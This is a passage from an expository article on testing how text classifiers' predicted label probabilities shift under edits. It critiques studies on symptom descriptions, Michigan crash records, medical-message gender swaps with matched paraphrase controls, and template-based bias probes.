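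The change in probabilities can also be interpreted as a Bayesian update, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the new evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. Noé and colleagues point out that their way of adding one distribution to another is the same calculation. In the example, multiplying the original probabilities by 0.5, 1.2, 3.5 and 1.0 gives the new ones, so the edit had the same effect as evidence seven times as likely under C as under A.

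With this approach, a factor can have a strong effect overall but almost no effect on one label. Noé and colleagues showed this with a conventional classifier that identified three iris species from flower measurements. For one flower, petal length contributed strongly to the prediction, with a total strength of 1.02, but its contribution for or against the species *virginica* was only about 0.01. Petal length helped the classifier choose between the other two species. The researchers describe their experiments as simple illustrations, and none involved text.

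When there are many labels, a tester can compare groups of them, for example skin diseases with all other diseases. Noé and colleagues use a balance, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' geometric mean probabilities, multiplied by a constant that depends on the group sizes. The geometric mean gives every label in a group equal weight, so a balance can move in the opposite direction to the group's total probability. A tester who wants the predicted probability of any skin disease needs to add up the probabilities of the skin disease labels instead.

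Like log-odds, centred log-ratios can be large for a label that remains very unlikely. Such a label also shifts the average used to centre every other label's value. It is therefore best to publish the change vector and the log-ratios together.

### Deleting symptoms one clause at a time

Ahmed's study of symptom descriptions, published in October 2026, is one of the few to report which label gained after an edit to a fine-tuned classifier. The classifier was Clef-Flash, a 9-billion-parameter model from Cloudflare that scores a fixed list of options without generating text. Ahmed fine-tuned it on 960 short descriptions, 40 for each of 24 diseases, and tested it on another 240. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 65.00% to 95.42%.

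Ahmed then wrote four new descriptions, each with four clauses about symptoms, and deleted one clause at a time:

| Disease described | Deleted clause | Probability before | Probability after | Top label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | silvery scales | over 99.99% | 0.12% | Impetigo (99.59%) |
| Psoriasis | any other | over 99.99% | almost unchanged | Psoriasis |
| Arthritis | painful, swollen joints | 98.69% | 8.18% | Cervical spondylosis (39.01%) |
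| Arthritis | stiff neck | 98.69% | 98.02% | Arthritis |
| Arthritis | weak muscles | 98.69% | 99.21% | Arthritis |
| Arthritis | difficulty walking | 98.69% | 99.25% | Arthritis |
| Asthma | any | almost 100% | almost unchanged | Asthma |
| Malaria | any | 99.98% | 99.96% to 99.99% | Malaria |

The asthma and malaria descriptions contained several typical symptoms, so the remaining clauses were enough to support the diagnosis. The psoriasis and arthritis predictions each depended on a single clause. Psoriasis fell by 99.88 percentage points and arthritis by 90.52, but the difference between them is much larger in log-odds against all the other diseases, where psoriasis fell by at least 15.9 and arthritis by 6.7.

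The two removals also shifted probability very differently. Without the silvery scales, nearly all of it went to impetigo, which Ahmed considers a reasonable diagnosis for an itchy, cracked and bleeding rash. Without the swollen joints, the top two labels for the arthritis description were cervical spondylosis, a neck disorder, at 39.01% and drug reaction at 36.64%. Cervical spondylosis fits a stiff neck and weak muscles, but Ahmed sees no obvious reason for drug reaction. Reporting only the top label would have left out drug reaction.

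It is unclear whether deleting the scales raised impetigo's logit or only lowered psoriasis's. Proportional sharing could help to distinguish the two. If only psoriasis's logit fell, impetigo must already have held about 99.7% of the tiny probability that the classifier gave to other diseases on the full description. By the same calculation, cervical spondylosis would have started at about 0.56% and drug reaction at about 0.52% for the arthritis text. Ahmed's tables don't give these starting values. Ahmed measures reallocation by the new top label's probability after the deletion, without subtracting its probability before. Subtracting it would make little difference for these two texts, but it would matter for a label that was already a close second.

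Ahmed acknowledges most of the study's other limits, which are serious. The results come from only four invented descriptions, and Ahmed did not test calibration. The classifier got only one psoriasis case in the test set wrong, and it labelled that case chicken pox, not impetigo. No clinician reviewed the descriptions, the choice of key symptoms or the plausibility of the new diagnoses. The accuracy of 95.42% may be slightly too high, because Ahmed used the test set to choose which version of the model to keep.

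Two much simpler linear classifiers, which used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, were more accurate on the same data. They reached 98.75%, with three errors against the large model's eleven. Ahmed could not run a paired significance test because the large model's individual predictions were not saved. Even so, the result suggests that distinctive words are enough to identify most of the diseases in this dataset. The large model may likewise have associated the word "silvery" with psoriasis without using the symptom it described. Deleting the clause removes both the word and the symptom, so it cannot show which one affected the prediction. Describing the scales in different words would be a better test.

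## Shifts summarised over a whole test set: the Michigan crash study

Ahmed tested single deletions in four short descriptions, whereas Chen and colleagues edited all 87,347 crash texts in their test set in three ways and summarised the resulting probability shifts with two percentages per label. They conclude that distraction shifts probability towards general unsafe driving and that teenage drivers shift it towards speed and stopping violations. Both conclusions depend on the choice of summary, which can hide most of the shifts for individual texts.

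The figures come from an October 2025 preprint. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of Texas crash narratives, cites a 2026 journal version with "probabilistic quantification" in its title instead of "probabilistic reasoning".

### The data and the classifier

In Michigan, the officer who investigates a crash records one hazardous action for each driver, such as failing to yield, or records that there was none. Chen and colleagues collected these records for two-vehicle crashes from 2019 to 2023, removed those without a valid entry and joined the records of the two drivers in each crash. This gave 582,307 crashes, which they split into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

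Chen and colleagues assembled the texts from 18 database fields about the crash, the drivers, the road and the surroundings, rather than using the officers' own accounts. They acknowledge that this may lose details an officer would have written down. It also makes the texts easy to edit cleanly. The researchers left out fatigue, alcohol and drugs, which appear in fewer than 1% of records and are known to be under-reported by officers.

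The researchers merged the officers' codes into five broad groups and added two labels for the crash as a whole, one for when neither driver took a hazardous action and one for when both did. In the "Speed and stopping violations" group, 89% of the drivers had the code for being unable to stop in the clear distance ahead, and only 10% had the code for driving too fast. "General unsafe driving" combines careless and reckless driving.

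The classifier was Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model with about a billion parameters. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 80%, compared with 71% for the best of four conventional classifiers. It did well mainly on the two most common labels, which together cover 77% of the test crashes.

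### Three edits to every text

In the first edit, the researchers marked one of the two drivers, chosen at random, as distracted and the other as not distracted. In the second, they marked both drivers as distracted. In the third, they changed both drivers' ages to 16 or 17. In the original records, about 4% of drivers were distracted and about 4% were that young, so the edited test sets describe a very unusual population of crashes.

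The first edit overwrites any distraction already in the record. If one driver was originally distracted, the edit is equally likely to leave the text unchanged or to move the distraction to the other driver. If both were distracted, it removes one distraction. The edit therefore adds no distracted driver in these texts. There are at most about 7,000 of them among the 87,347, too few to distort the overall figures much, but the tester could easily have analysed them separately.

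The random choice of driver is a bigger problem, because the reported shift mixes two very different cases. Officers blamed exactly one driver in about 96% of the test crashes. The edit made the blamed driver distracted in roughly half of these and the other driver distracted in the rest. A distracted driver who runs into the car ahead is very different from one who is hit while waiting at a red light. Chen and colleagues list the inability to separate hazardous actions by driver as a limitation, although the original records do show which driver the officer blamed.

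The teenage edit has a similar weakness. It changes both ages at once, so it cannot show what the classifier would predict when one driver is young and the other is older.

### The two measures

For each label, Chen and colleagues took the classifier's probability for every text in the test set and found the median, the middle value when all the probabilities are in order. They also found the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the value a quarter of the way up the order and the value three quarters of the way up. They then calculated how much each had changed, as a percentage of its original value:

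Δmed = (median after − median before) / median before × 100%

ΔIQR = (IQR after − IQR before) / IQR before × 100%

They chose these measures because the classes were imbalanced. Rare labels usually get low probabilities, so comparing raw probabilities would mostly reflect how common each label is.

The table shows the changes in the median alongside each label's frequency and the classifier's recall, which is the share of crashes recorded with that label that the classifier identified. The paper reports some small changes only as below 10% in either direction.

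| Label | Share of test crashes | Recall | Δmed, one driver distracted | Δmed, both distracted | Δmed, both aged 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and stopping violations | 40.2% | 0.96 | below 10% | −1.46% | +16.06% |
| Right-of-way and traffic control violations | 36.9% | 0.82 | −5.52% | −0.69% | +8.97% |
| Lane and direction violations | 9.6% | 0.75 | below 10% | +21.98% | −8.79% |
| Manoeuvring and signalling errors | 6.1% | 0.51 | below 10% | below 10% | −2.96% |
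| General unsafe driving | 2.9% | 0.00 | +45.89% | +26.71% | −12.67% |
| No hazardous action | 2.4% | 0.14 | −17.65% | +3.53% | −14.12% |
| Both drivers took hazardous actions | 1.8% | 0.02 | +1.04% | +56.76% | −2.70% |

The paper gives much lower shares for the last two labels, 0.364% and 0.264%. These are the number of such crashes in the test set divided by the number of crashes in the whole dataset.

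Many of the changes look sensible. The median rose for general unsafe driving when one driver was distracted, and for the label that puts both drivers at fault when two were. The size of the changes is harder to interpret.

### Large percentages of small probabilities

Chen and colleagues report the percentages without the medians behind them, so the medians in this example are invented. If a label's median probability rises from 0.010 to 0.0146, it increases by 46%, but by less than half a percentage point. A rise from 0.40 to 0.464 in another label's median is an increase of only 16%, but it amounts to 6.4 percentage points.

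The paper's other results do limit how large the medians can be. At least half of the texts have a probability at or above the median, so the median cannot be more than twice the average. If the classifier's average probability for a label roughly matches the label's frequency, the original median for "both drivers took hazardous actions" was at most 3.5%, and its 56.76% rise was at most 2.0 percentage points. By the same reasoning, the rise for general unsafe driving with one distracted driver was at most 2.6 points.

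The precision and recall for speed and stopping violations imply that the classifier chose this label for about 44% of the texts. The label therefore had a probability above 50% in fewer than half of them, so its median probability was at most 50%. With teenage drivers, a rise of 16.06% could have been as much as eight percentage points. The smallest of the three headline percentages may therefore represent the largest shift in probability, although only upper limits on the shifts are known.

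A relative rise cannot establish Chen and colleagues' claim that the label blaming both drivers became the "dominant explanation" for crashes with two distracted drivers. If the assumption about the average holds, the label's median after the edit was no higher than 5.5%, so some other label was far more probable in at least half of the texts. Rafe and Das point out that the Michigan study reported no audit of calibration, so the assumption is untested.

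Class imbalance is a weak reason for using relative changes. Subtracting a label's original median from its new one already removes the advantage of common labels. Dividing that difference by the original median magnifies changes in rare labels and limits how much common ones can increase, since a label with a median of 0.90 can't rise by more than about 11%. Relative changes are useful for very small probabilities, where they are close to relative changes in the odds and so can show how strongly a rare label responded. But a reader needs the original median to know whether the response matters in practice.

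### Medians do not have to balance

Some results were unexpected. With one distracted driver, the median for right-of-way violations fell by 5.52%, and with two, the median for "no hazardous action" rose by 3.53%. Chen and colleagues attribute such changes to "residual balancing", the shifts needed to offset changes in other labels, and warn against reading them as evidence about risk.

Gains and losses must balance within each text, but medians taken over many texts need not, as a small invented example with three texts and three labels shows:

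| | Label A | Label B | Label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Text 2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.6 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Text 3 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.6 |
| Median | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |

The gains and losses balance in every row, but all three medians double. The edit made the classifier's predictions less certain without favouring any label.

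Something similar may have happened when Chen and colleagues marked both drivers as distracted. The medians for three labels rose by more than 20%, while those for the two most common labels fell by less than 1.5%. The classifier may have given those three labels higher probabilities because both drivers were distracted. Unusual texts may also have made its predictions less certain in general, which would tend to raise the medians for labels that are seldom the first choice. The medians do not show which explanation is right, and the study had no neutral rewording for comparison.

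Balancing may also be too weak to explain the fall in right-of-way violations. Suppose the probability of general unsafe driving rose by 45.89% in one text and the other six labels shrank in proportion. If that probability started at 3%, close to the label's frequency in the data, the others would fall by only 1.4%. It would have to start at about 11% for the others to fall by 5.52%. This is only a rough check because the medians do not describe changes in a single text, but it suggests that the edit also lowered the classifier's score for right-of-way violations relative to other labels.

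The researchers also applied the caution unevenly. When "no hazardous action" fell by 17.65% with one distracted driver, they took it as a sign that the model had detected more risk, but when the same label rose with two distracted drivers, they attributed the rise to balancing. For teenage drivers, they treated the increases as findings and most of the decreases as side effects. A tester who sorts results this way will nearly always confirm what they expected. These results would have been a proper test if the researchers had written down the expected direction for each label before running the edits.

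### Spread across texts is not uncertainty

With one distracted driver, the IQR for general unsafe driving widened by 54.46%, and the IQR for "no hazardous action" narrowed by 16.16%. Chen and colleagues interpret the narrowing as the model becoming less uncertain about that label. However, the IQR measures how much a probability varies between texts, not how certain the classifier is about each one. A classifier that gives a label 0.50 in every text is as uncertain as possible about whether the label applies, but its IQR is zero. If it gives the label 0.01 in half of the texts and 0.99 in the rest, the IQR is very wide even though the classifier is almost certain each time.

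Many of the changes in IQR also add little information to the changes in the median. If an edit multiplied a label's probability by 0.85 in every text, the median and the IQR would both fall by 15%. The results for teenage drivers roughly fit this pattern. The median and IQR fell by 14.12% and 13.58% for "no hazardous action", by 12.67% and 10.56% for general unsafe driving, and by 8.79% and 8.33% for lane and direction violations. Chen and colleagues take the narrower ranges to mean that the model's predictions became more consistent, but a proportional fall in the probabilities would narrow the ranges by itself.

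The change in the IQR is more informative when it differs from the change in the median. For speed and stopping violations with teenage drivers, the median rose by 16.06% and the IQR by only 1.09%, so the edit did not raise every probability by the same proportion. It may have raised low probabilities more than high ones, which had less room to rise. With one distracted driver, the median for the label that blames both drivers barely changed (+1.04%), but its IQR narrowed (−13.51%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a single distracted driver made shared blame less plausible. This could be true of crashes where the label had been fairly probable, but the two percentages do not show which crashes those were.

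Both summaries can also miss a large effect. Suppose an edit made general unsafe driving the most probable label in 20,000 of the 87,347 texts, all of which were already in the top quarter for that label's probability. The median and quartiles would not change, so Δmed and ΔIQR would both be zero.

The opposite error is also possible, because the median text before the edit may not be the median text afterwards. If three texts have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the edit changes them to 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02, the median is still 0.02 even though every text's probability has changed.

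### Labels that the classifier almost never predicts

The two labels with the largest rises also have the lowest recall. Of the 2,515 test crashes that officers recorded as general unsafe driving, the classifier identified at most 12. It identified fewer than 40 of the 1,540 in which both drivers took hazardous actions. The conventional classifiers also did poorly on these labels. XGBoost found 12% of the general unsafe driving cases, but only 8% of its predictions of that label were correct.

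The probabilities can be useful even when recall is low, because a rare label may almost never rank first despite having an accurate probability. Suppose that in a certain kind of crash, officers record careless driving 20% of the time and failure to stop 60% of the time. A perfect classifier would give general unsafe driving, the label that covers careless driving, a probability of 0.20 and would always predict failure to stop. Its recall for general unsafe driving on these crashes would be zero, but the 0.20 would still be useful because the label applies to only 2.9% of crashes overall.

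Some evidence suggests that the Michigan classifier's probabilities are informative in this way. When it predicted general unsafe driving, it was right 39% of the time, about 14 times the label's base rate. When it predicted the label that blames both drivers, it was right 69% of the time, or 39 times the base rate. But it predicted unsafe driving at most about 30 times and the both-drivers label roughly 50 times. These predictions cover the texts where each label's probability was highest, while a change in the median concerns texts whose probabilities rank in the middle.

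The probability may carry very little information for crashes in the middle of the order. The classifier could give general unsafe driving roughly the same small probability for most crashes, with differences unrelated to careless driving. An edit could then raise the median by 46% without showing much about how the classifier connects distraction with careless driving.

A tester could use the unedited texts to find out which account is closer to the truth. One check is how often a random crash with the label gets a higher probability than a random crash without it. A result of 50% would mean the probability is useless for ranking, and 100% would mean it ranks perfectly. The tester should also check calibration, especially at the low probabilities where most texts lie. Chen and colleagues report neither check.

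The study by Rafe and Das makes the favourable account more plausible, though not for this classifier in particular. They tested Jev on Texas police narratives. Jev is a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and generates no text. Its probabilities ranked cases well but overstated how common the events were. Recalibrating them on human labels reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. Calibration varied between models, so these results cannot replace an audit of the Michigan classifier. If that classifier also overstates how common rare labels are, the limits calculated above for the two rare labels would be too low.

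Recall also depends on the officers' codes. Zhang, Kwigizile and Oh (2016), in *Automated Hazardous Action Classification Using Natural Language Processing and Machine-Learning Techniques*, noted that the recorded hazardous action sometimes disagrees with the written account in the same crash report. Some of the classifier's apparent misses may therefore be reasonable, but coding errors could hardly explain a recall this close to zero.

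### What the pairs could have shown

Chen and colleagues had an original and three edited versions of every test text, so they could have calculated the change in each label's probability between the original and each edit. The averages of these changes, unlike changes in the median, must sum to zero across the labels. In the example with three texts, the average change is zero for each of the three labels, correctly showing that no label gained overall. The average total variation distance would show that the probabilities of individual texts had still moved.

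Alongside the medians, the share of texts in which general unsafe driving gained probability would show whether the effect was widespread or came from a minority of crashes. The largest and smallest changes would show whether any texts responded strongly. A count of changes in the top label, listed by old and new label, would show whether anyone using the classifier's predictions would notice a difference. If two distracted drivers made shared blame the dominant explanation, thousands of texts should have changed to that label.

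The tester could also divide the pairs into groups. The database records the type of crash, so it would be easy to check whether distraction had the same effect in rear-end collisions as in collisions at an angle. It would be even more useful to separate the pairs in which the blamed driver became distracted from those in which the other driver did. A classifier that uses the details of the crash should probably respond differently to the two groups, whereas one that reacts to the word "distracted" anywhere in the text would respond to both in much the same way.

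In about half of the crashes that already had one distracted driver, the random edit moved the distraction to the other driver, so the original and edited texts have the same number of distracted drivers. Any shift in those pairs comes from changing which driver was distracted, not from adding distraction.

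## Separating the intended factor from any rewording

In the medical exam test by Yang and colleagues described earlier, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers on 14.9% of the 919 questions after a gender swap and on 14.1% after a paraphrase. The researchers had already removed the questions in which gender matters clinically. If swapping the gender had no more effect than paraphrasing, a difference at least this large would arise about 27% of the time (p = 0.27).

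A version with 70 billion parameters, almost nine times as many, changed its answers less often. It changed 7.4% of them after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.038). The larger model does seem to respond to gender, but most of the answers it changed after the gender swap would probably have changed after any rewording of similar size.

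The Michigan study had no such comparison, so some of the shift that Chen and colleagues attribute to distraction may also be due to changed wording.

### The argument for a comparison edit

Yang and colleagues argue from such results that a tester can change a factor such as gender only by changing words, and that language models respond to changed words even when the meaning stays the same. The shift in prediction between the two texts in a pair therefore mixes a response to the factor with a response to the wording. To credit the factor with an effect, the tester has to show that this shift is larger than the shift after a comparison edit, a change that should not affect the prediction.

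How much rewording matters depends on the classifier. If paraphrasing never changed a classifier's probabilities, the raw shift would need no correction, but a tester cannot know this without trying some paraphrases.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment comes in several versions. Suppose they want to know how losing ten kilograms affects the risk of heart disease. People can lose weight through dieting, surgery or illness, and the effect on the heart will differ. Losing ten kilograms has a single effect only if every way of doing it leads to the same outcome, an assumption epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance.

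For a classifier f, let x(v, k) be the text that gives the target factor the value v in the wording k. The assumption is then

f(x(v, k)) = f(x(v, k′))

for any two wordings k and k′. It fails if the classifier gives different probabilities for "a 34-year-old woman" and "a female patient aged 34". In that case, "the effect of the patient's sex" is not one number, because it depends on how the tester writes the sex into the text.

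One remedy is to define the edit so narrowly that only one wording fits, but the result then applies only to that wording. Another is to try many wordings and check whether the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead estimate an average effect over the wordings they used and compare it with the average effect of neutral rewordings. They acknowledge that this measures the effect of particular texts rather than the effect of gender itself.

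### Matching the size of the edit

For each edited text, Yang and colleagues calculated the share of tokens that the target edit had changed. They then had another language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original while changing about the same share. If the result was off by more than half a percentage point, a program sent GPT-5.2 the measured share and had it try again, up to 50 times.

One of the test texts is a 58-token message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, as does the matched paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

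A control paraphrase must change about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger paraphrases cause larger shifts. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 patient messages and case summaries, using paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As the share rose, the flip rate went from 6% to 14% for whether the patient could manage at home and from 5% to 13% for whether the patient should visit a clinic. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase of half the text would therefore make the swap look harmless, and a one-word paraphrase would exaggerate the effect of a complete rewrite.

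Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler comparison edit, adding an irrelevant opening sentence such as "A family member came with me to the appointment." Compared with this edit, adding exclamations and words like "really" appeared to have large effects on both Llama models. On the question about managing at home, it produced 26 percentage points more flips than the opening sentence in the 8B model and 10 more in the 70B model. Compared with paraphrases of similar size, the difference fell to 17 points in the 8B model and 2 in the 70B model.

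Large edits are hard to match with paraphrases of similar size. When the target edit changed 5% of the tokens or less, 97.5% of the paraphrases came within the tolerance. When it changed more than 20%, only 21.9% did, and the others fell short by an average of 27 percentage points. Paraphrases that change too little text set too low a baseline for the target edit's effect. This matters little for the gender swaps, which were small, but it may exaggerate the effect of the expressive language.

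### Testing the excess

Some texts are sensitive to every change, for example because two answers are almost equally probable. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the two edits within each text. If p_i is the class distribution for the original text, q_i the distribution after the target edit and r_i the distribution after the paraphrase, the excess for text i is

e_i = D(p_i, q_i) − D(p_i, r_i)

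where D is KL or Jensen-Shannon divergence, the two measures of distance between distributions described earlier. If an ambiguous question shifts by 0.30 after the gender swap and by 0.28 after the paraphrase, it contributes an excess of only 0.02. A paired t-test then checks whether the average excess is above zero by more than chance variation between texts would explain.

A flip rate is a single figure for the whole dataset, so it needs a different test. Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap. They draw texts at random from the dataset, with repeats allowed, until they have a new dataset of the original size, keeping each text's target edit and paraphrase together. They do this 1,000 times and calculate the excess flip rate each time. The p-value is the share of these datasets in which the excess is zero or negative.

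Running many tests produces false alarms. With a threshold of 0.05, twelve independent tests of edits that have no effect would give at least one significant result 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the twelve would need a p-value below about 0.004. This makes false alarms rare but also makes real effects harder to detect.

These tests measure whether the target edit causes a larger shift, whatever its direction. When the tester expects a particular direction, regression is more informative. For a classifier with two labels, let y_i be the change in log-odds when the paraphrase is replaced by the gender-swapped text, and let d_i be +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The model is

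y_i = β d_i + error

If half the swaps go in each direction, β is half the difference between the two average changes. Suppose swaps to female lower the log-odds of "professor" by 0.7 on average and swaps to male raise them by 0.3. Then β is (−0.7 − 0.3)/2 = −0.5. The two changes would differ in size like this if swapping in either direction also lowered the log-odds by 0.2. That shared effect cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

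The regression also estimates the size of the effect, which the excess does not. Suppose rewording shifts each text's log-odds by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The average size of a shift after a paraphrase is then 0.40. If a gender swap adds exactly 0.5 to every text's log-odds on top of the same random movement, the average size rises to 0.58. The excess is 0.18, about a third of the true effect, because the random movement sometimes offsets the effect of the swap.

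### Checking that the tests work

To check that the method could detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues tried it on an edit that should have a very large one. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed for 87% of the texts with Llama-3.1-8B and 96% with the 70B model, and every measure was far higher than in the paraphrase comparison.

They also tried an edit that should have no effect, making the patient one year older and asking the same question. Nothing was significant for the 70B model. For the 8B model, only one of the five measures, KL divergence, was significant, and its p-value of 0.046 was just below the usual threshold. One borderline result among so many tests is unsurprising.

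Yang and colleagues ran a simulation to compare how often each measure would detect an effect of known size. They imitated a paraphrase by adding random noise to the models' real log-odds, and a target edit by adding the same kind of noise plus a further random shift. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of noise and effect size.

KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence detected moderate effects reliably. The flip rate usually detected them about 5% of the time, no more often than it would raise a false alarm. Two other measures based only on the answers did just as badly: mutual information, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other, and phi, the correlation between the two answers. When the simulated model answered "yes" to 99 of 100 texts, they detected nothing. When there was no real effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time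 on average, close to the intended 5%.

The gap may be smaller for a fine-tuned classifier. In the simulation, each answer was a random draw from the model's probabilities, so answers could change even when the probabilities did not. A classifier that always reports its most probable label doesn't have this noise, but its flip rate would still miss any shift in the probabilities that doesn't change that label.

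### Published findings tested again

MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues, appeared to show that gender and writing style influence language models' medical decisions more than clinicians'. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with matched paraphrases. They used two Llama models, 100 texts, three yes-or-no questions and four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding expressive language. They applied five measures to each combination of model, question and edit, which gave 120 tests.

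Only 5 of the 120 were significant after correction, all for expressive language in the smaller model. Swapping the gender never produced more than one extra flip per 100 texts. But the benchmark is small, and on some questions the models gave nearly the same answer to every text, so an effect on those questions would be hard to detect from the flip rate.

The second reanalysis, of the professor and nurse biographies described earlier, found a clear effect. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.49 relative to paraphrasing, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than after paraphrasing, a difference of about 31 of the 4,472 biographies.

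The smaller Qwen3-8B had a slightly larger shift of 0.52. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, its excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.093), but the shift in log-odds was still clear at 0.55.

The third dataset was DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark by Tamkin and colleagues in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. Yang and colleagues used 70 scenarios and changed the person's gender, race or age from a reference profile of a white 60-year-old man. In Llama-3.1-70B, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Changing the age to 100 lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of the matched paraphrases in either Llama model. The original study tested Claude 2.0, so this result does not contradict it.

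The DiscrimEval result is weaker evidence against bias than it may appear, because the tests compared only the sizes of the shifts, not their direction. Paraphrases that raise the log-odds in some scenarios and lower them in others can produce large shifts that average to zero, whereas the change of race moved the average by one unit. Yang and colleagues did not use regression here because each profile differed from a single reference instead of forming two opposite swaps. A tester could still subtract the log-odds after the paraphrase from the log-odds after the change of race in each scenario, and check whether the average difference was above zero.

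The effects of paraphrasing do not always average to zero, however. Yang and colleagues also used the older model GPT-2 Large to repeat Q-Pain, a test of whether models deny pain treatment to patients of some races more than others. Changing the race from White to Asian lowered the log-odds of treatment by a significant 0.087 relative to adding an irrelevant sentence, but by only 0.004 relative to a matched paraphrase. The average DiscrimEval shift after paraphrasing would show whether something similar happened there.

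### Why repeated sampling is not enough

Prompted models usually sample their answers, so the same text can receive different ones. A simpler baseline is how much the answers vary when the unchanged text is run several times. Yang and colleagues did this for MedPerturb, sampling ten answers for every version of every text.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. Only 2 of those 14 effects also differed significantly from the effects of the matched paraphrases. A tester who compared the edits only with repeated sampling would have attributed the other 12 effects to gender or style, though rewording alone may explain them.

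The two comparisons used different statistics, so their results are not exactly comparable. Repeated sampling used ten written answers per text, while the paraphrase tests used either the model's probabilities or a majority vote over three written answers. Yang and colleagues do not estimate how much of the difference in results comes from this difference in statistics.

The limits of repeated sampling are clearer with a fine-tuned classifier that reports its class distribution. Running the same text again gives the same probabilities, so the reference shift is zero, and even a tiny shift after an edit exceeds it. Measuring how sensitive the classifier is to changes in text requires changing the text.

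### Objections to the comparison

A paraphrase may change the meaning of the text. If it does, a change in the classifier's output is justified, but the comparison shift becomes too large, and a real effect of the target factor may not exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their examples illustrates it. When instructed to make a very large paraphrase of the message about aching arms, GPT-5.2 added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and extended the question of whether to worry by asking whether the problem was urgent. Both additions could reasonably affect advice about visiting a clinic.

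Such changes are less likely in paraphrases of one or two words, the kind relevant to gender swaps. For larger edits, a person should read a sample of the paraphrases. Using two kinds of comparison edit also helps, since a result that holds against both does not depend on one flawed set of paraphrases.

A non-significant result also doesn't prove that the factor has no effect. For the small DeepSeek model, the gender swap produced 0.8 percentage points more flips than the paraphrase. A rough 95% confidence interval for the true excess, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −2 to +3.5 points. The larger model's excess of 1.4 points lies well inside that range, so the results don't show that the two models differ. A tester who wants to claim that an effect is negligible should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check that the whole interval lies below that size.

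An average can also hide large effects on a few texts. The flip rates imply that the gender swap changed about 137 answers and the paraphrase about 130, but they may not have affected the same questions. Gender could have determined the answer to some of the 137 while paraphrasing happened to change the answer to others.

To find texts where the gender swap matters more than rewording, a tester could write 20 matched paraphrases of each text and check whether the swap causes a larger shift than all of them. If the swap were no different from a paraphrase, it would still cause the largest shift of the 21 edits by chance in about one text in 21, or 44 of the 919 questions. The tester would therefore have to repeat the comparison with new paraphrases for the texts that stood out.

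### When the template causes the shift

A matched paraphrase cannot correct for every problem with wording. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, studied tests that insert a group's name into a fixed sentence. They filled templates such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" with the names of six racial or ethnic groups and measured how often a classifier misjudged the sentiment.

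Most of their evidence comes from models in the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families, fine-tuned to label film-review sentences as positive, neutral or negative. On templates originally written at Amazon, most of these classifiers mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the sentence said "White" than on average across the groups. All were less likely to mislabel a sentence as positive when it said "White". Prompted models showed a similar pattern.

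Kohankhaki and colleagues do not believe that the models are biased against white people. English texts often mention a person's race when the person is not white but omit it when the person is, a habit linguists call markedness. "White cartoonist" is therefore an unusual phrase, and a classifier may respond to how unusual it is. Alternatively, texts that mention whiteness may often be about racism or conflict, which would give the word itself negative associations. In either case, the result would mainly reflect the word "white" and be weak evidence of how the classifier treats ordinary texts about white people.

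The explanation is still a conjecture, as they acknowledge. Testing it properly would require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race consistently. They did find similar irregularities for gender and sexuality, where texts also leave one group unstated. The newer models in the study tended to have smaller gaps between groups. Across the three sets of templates, the range in the groups' rates of wrongly negative labels averaged 0.207 for Llama-2-13B and 0.020 for Llama-3-8B.

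Replacing "a person who" with "someone who" changes about as much text as inserting "White", but only the insertion makes the sentence unusual, so it could cause a larger shift for reasons unrelated to bias. Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest also testing the sentence with no race, or with a neutral placeholder such as "[RACE]". If adding any race to "a cartoonist" lowers the predicted sentiment, part of the shift comes from mentioning race at all. The version without a race is not a perfect reference, because readers and models may associate it with people of several groups.

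The choice of template adds a further source of error. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* found that rewording a template without altering its meaning can change the measured bias. A tester who uses templates should write several and report how much the result varies between them.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested only prompted models, so their figures do not measure how much a fine-tuned classifier responds to paraphrasing. Fine-tuned classifiers do respond to changes that should not matter, as BERT and RoBERTa sometimes did when the CheckList study swapped place names.

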